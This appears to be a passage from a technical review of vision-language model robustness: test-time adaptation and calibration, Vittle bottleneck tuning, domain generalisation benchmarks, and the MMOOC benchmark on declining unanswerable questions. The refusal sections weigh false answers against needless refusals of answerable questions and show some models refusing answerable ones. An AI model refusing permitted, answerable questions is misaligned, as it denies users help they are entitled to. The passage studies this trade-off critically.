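ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) · |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

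where *n*<sub>b</sub> of the *N* predictions fall in bin *b*. The table gives results for a small CLIP model in per cent. "Specialised" covers ten datasets of subjects such as aircraft, flowers and satellite images. "Shifted" covers four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and other art. The calibration error is an average over ImageNet and these variants.

| Method | Accuracy, specialised | Accuracy, shifted | Calibration error |
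|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 40.7 | 6.1 |
| TPT | 57.8 | 43.8 | 16.4 |
| C-TPT | 57.4 | 42.7 | 12.0 |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6 | 44.9 | 25.0 |
| ECALP | 59.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 |

C-TPT adds a term to TPT's objective that is meant to preserve calibration. BoostAdapter and ECALP also use information from earlier test images. The newest methods beat TPT by at most one or two points in these averages. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet doesn't drop, and TPT raises it from 58.2% to 60.7%. But every method in the table makes calibration worse.

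The gains don't transfer reliably to other contrastive models. With SigLIP, which has a different training objective, one method raised average accuracy on the shifted sets from 67.3% to 72.4%, but six of the seven methods lowered it on the specialised datasets. Adaptation also adds little to a model that developers have already tuned. On MaPLe, a version of CLIP with learned prompts, four of the eight methods that treat each image separately reduced accuracy. These methods also need 64 versions of every test image, which takes a lot of computation for a small gain.

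Bang, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, argue that the underlying difficulty is that the model has no outside evidence and must correct uncertain predictions using only its own outputs. They propose paying people to label a few selected test images. The model must give its prediction before it receives the label, so the label can only improve later answers. This seems more promising for a persistent shift, such as a new camera or a new type of product, than for a single strange photograph.

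### Training the model to ignore noise

Training can supply what a model lacks, for instance through captions from annotators who were asked for positions, and reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a skill with less harm to others. Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning, or Vittle, has a different aim. Oh and colleagues designed it to make a VLM less sensitive to differences that don't affect the answer, such as blur or a typing error. It follows the information bottleneck principle, which seeks internal vectors *Z* that maximise

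*I*(*Z*; *Y*) − *β* · *I*(*Z*; *X*)

Here *X* is the query, *Y* the desired response, *I* mutual information and *β* a constant. The first term rewards keeping information that predicts the response, and the second penalises keeping anything else about the query.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large model, so Vittle approximates them. It inserts a small trainable layer after the 24th of the language model's 32 layers. For each token, this layer outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution and draws a random vector from it. The remaining layers receive a mixture of this vector and the original one, in equal parts once training is complete. Training uses the usual score for the reference answer, but also penalises each distribution for differing from a common one, called the prior. A sharp and a blurred image of a cup call for the same answer, so preserving the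 difference between them adds to the penalty without improving the score.

The table compares ordinary instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5 7B with two versions of Vittle. A GPT-4o judge scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The altered inputs cover nine kinds of change to the images, nine to the text and nine to both.

| Training | Unaltered | Images altered | Text altered | Both altered |
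|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Vittle, learned prior | 76.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 62.7 |
| Vittle, fixed prior | 76.1 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 64.4 |

The version with a fixed prior gains 2.1 points when both inputs are altered and loses 1.7 when neither is. In a mix of these two kinds of query, about 45% would have to be altered before the average score improved. If only the images were altered, the share would have to be 68%. That makes the fixed prior a poor choice for a general assistant. It could make sense for a robot with a dirty lens, although training the model on blurred images would be an obvious alternative.

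Vittle also improved results on two of three sets of unusual real-world queries, and on all three when it used the learned prior. The average over four multiple-choice benchmarks barely changed. Training took about 20% longer, but answering took almost no extra time.

The evidence for the theory behind the method is mixed. Oh and colleagues measured EMID, their information-based estimate of how much a shift lowers performance. The learned prior reduced EMID from 0.026 to 0.021, while the fixed prior reduced it only to 0.025. Yet the judge scored the fixed prior higher on all three kinds of altered input, the reverse of the EMID ranking.

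Vittle can help with noisy images and careless wording, but it adds no knowledge of a new task. It could even make task discrepancy worse when the reference answers seldom depend on left and right, because its penalty then favors discarding information about position. Oh and colleagues didn't test this.

### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Vittle's goal resembles that of domain generalisation, which Li and colleagues define as training a model on labelled data from some domains so that it performs well in another, unseen domain. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight of the many techniques proposed for this with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data.

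Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, tested 7,402 smaller networks rather than VLMs. These networks classified actions from video, sound and motion, detected motor faults from vibration and noise, or predicted sentiment from speech and facial expressions. All methods had the same data splits and the same budget for tuning their settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for networks trained on several domains and tested on a new one. The last column shows the accuracy a network can reach when trained on the new domain itself.

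| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the special methods offer only marginal gains. That fits the results on the sentiment task, but the gain on motor faults was more than eight points. The best method also varies by task, and a developer can't know in advance which it will be. MBCD did best on kitchen actions but came last on motor faults, below ordinary training.

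MOOSA, which adds extra training tasks such as predicting one type of input from another, did better than the conclusion implies. In all ten combinations of dataset and input type that the paper tabulates for training on several domains, its average accuracy was 1.0 to 8.3 points higher than ordinary training's. The large gap between the special methods and networks trained on the new domain is harder to dispute. On motor faults, those networks scored 21.6 points higher than the best special method.

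These networks all chose from fixed labels or ratings and didn't have to follow a written prompt, so the results can't show how much a VLM would gain from similar techniques. But the results are a good reason to compare any new robust tuning method with ordinary training under equal conditions, as Oh and colleagues did for Vittle on a smaller scale.

### Why refusals need more than one score

If a model can't answer reliably, declining may be the best response. Whether it declines at the right times is harder to measure than it looks. Suppose researchers test four models on 100 questions that a picture can't answer and 100 that it can, with these invented results:

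| Model | Unanswerable, refused | Answerable, correct | Answerable, wrong | Answerable, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 72 | 26 | 2 |

Model A looks perfect if only the unanswerable questions are scored, although it is useless. B looks best on the answerable questions, but it made up an answer to every unanswerable one. Scoring both kinds reveals these failures but can't separate C from D, which both score 70 on one kind and 72 on the other. D gives wrong answers to 26 of the answerable questions and C to only 8. C is better when mistakes are dangerous, but D may be more pleasant to use when they aren't. A benchmark has to count wrong answers and needless refusals separately to tell C and D apart.

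The benefit of making a model refuse more often also depends on what share of questions are answerable. If 950 of every 1,000 user questions are answerable and the model gives false answers to the other 50, a change that prevents 20% of those false answers prevents 10 errors. If the change also makes the model refuse another 3% of the answerable questions, it causes about 29 needless refusals.

### Eight ways to shift a question

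*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 41,000 image-question pairs with both kinds of question. Five types of question can't be answered from the image and general knowledge, so the model should decline. Three other types contain something false or irrelevant but can still be answered, at least in part. The examples below apply these types to the photograph of the cup and the plate.

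| Type | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "What is next to it?" | Decline |
| False premise | "What colour is the spoon?" (there is none) | Decline |
| Uncertain space or physics | "Which object is further back?" (the depth is unclear) | Decline |
| Unclear logic or symbols | "What comes next in the plate's pattern?" (too little is visible) | Decline |
| Missing background | "Who owns the cup?" | Decline |
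| Misleading premise | "In this photograph from 1920, which object is on the left?" | The cup |
| Partly answerable | "Which object is on the left, and who owns it?" | The cup; the owner is unknown |
| Mismatched setting | "At this beach picnic, which object is on the left?" | The cup |

The questions are yes-or-no, multiple-choice or open-ended. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen3.5-122B generated many of them. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 then judged whether each generated question was answerable, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed. People checked the remaining questions. Three other language models judged the responses. Their verdicts on whether a response was a refusal matched human verdicts in 96.78% of sampled cases.

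The next table gives results for seven of the 18 models on open-ended questions. The percentages are averages of the published refusal rates over the five unanswerable question types and of the published accuracies over the three answerable ones.

| Model | Unanswerable, refused | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| o1 | 51.2 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42.0 | 81.3 |
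| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.8 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.4 | 29.0 |

Gemma 4 refuses 24 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than Qwen3.5 but correctly answers 11 points fewer of the answerable ones. This looks like a trade-off between false answers and needless refusals, but the accuracy figure can't confirm it because it counts wrong answers and refusals together, as in the invented example. Models don't always have to trade one for the other, since the leading models do much better than LLaVA-1.5 on both kinds of question.

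The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro need checking. On answerable questions, Claude averages 74.7% in the yes-or-no format but only 27.3% in the open-ended one, where the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reaches 59.3%. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why a frontier model scores so low, but the cause could be how they prompted it or processed its replies.

The sample may also be much smaller than 41,000. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if each combination of type and format had 50 questions. A rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between models in a single category could easily be due to chance.

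GPT-4o, o1 and o3 seem able to detect more unanswerable questions than they refuse. When asked whether each generated question could be answered, the three models agreed, and people then confirmed or corrected the label. When asked the open-ended questions themselves, each model refused only 41% to 51% of the unanswerable ones. Some of the difference could come from corrected labels and from questions that didn't go through this filter. A request for an answer may also lead a model to give one, even if it would call the same question unanswerable when asked to judge that.

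Question format also has a large effect on refusals. Qwen3-VL 8B refused 86% of open-ended questions with a false premise but only 14% of multiple-choice ones. When questions involved uncertain space or physics, it refused only 22% of open-ended questions but 70% of multiple-choice ones. No model refused more than 36% of these open-ended questions. Even models that correctly distinguish left from right may therefore guess when a photograph doesn't show which object is further away.

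### Teaching a model to decline

Changing the prompt can improve how a model handles unanswerable questions without any training. When Zhu and colleagues explicitly told Qwen3-VL 8B to refuse such questions, it handled them better but did worse on answerable ones. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning gave a better balance between the two. The researchers suggest as a possible explanation that writing out the steps helps the model identify the false premise separately from the part it can answer.

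They also fine-tuned three small models. After supervised fine-tuning, the score for how well the models justified their refusals rose by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 14 points in Qwen3-VL 2B and by 2 in Qwen3-VL 8B, but fell by 2 in InternVL3 2B. All three models dropped by 3.7 to 5.2 points on MMStar, a general test of visual understanding.

Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered MMStar scores by only 1.7 to 2.4 points. But it also improved the justifications less, by 1.5 to 6 points. The MMStar losses resemble the damage from other narrow fine-tuning, so mixing in the original instruction data might reduce them.

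### Can confidence show when to decline?

A developer could instead let the model answer only when its confidence is high enough. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the probability of being correct is *p*, answering is worthwhile when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. This rule depends on calibration, because a model that reports 85% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will answer and lose an average of 1 point per question.

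Sheng and colleagues' results show that the unadapted CLIP model can stay well calibrated even when its accuracy drops sharply. Its accuracy falls from 58.2% on ImageNet photographs to 33.3% on sketches, but its calibration error rises only from 2.0 to 3.1 points. On ImageNet-R, which contains other kinds of art, the error is 1.0 points. CLIP's confidence on these images falls roughly in line with its accuracy.

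The exception is ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. CLIP's accuracy on it is 21.8% and its calibration error is 21.3 points, which would put its average confidence at about 43% if it is consistently overconfident. The selection of the images exaggerates the problem, because photographs that one classifier got wrong are likely to mislead others too, including some that appear easy by every signal available to a model. But users don't choose their photographs to suit a model, and a system that receives many misleading ones could answer far too often.

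A model that is well calibrated on familiar categories may not reliably give lower confidence to images from unfamiliar ones. Sheng and colleagues removed half the categories from CLIP's list in each specialised dataset and checked whether images from the missing categories received lower confidence. In random pairs of one image from a listed category and one from a missing category, the listed one had the higher confidence about 66% of the time (chance is 50%). All seven adaptation methods they tested for this lowered the figure, by 0.6 to 4.1 points.

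These measurements cover only classification with contrastive models. Confidence is harder to define for a generative VLM, which can give the word "cup" a low probability just because "mug" would also be correct. Before relying on a confidence threshold, a developer would need to check it on labelled examples of the new inputs, including questions that the pictures can't answer.
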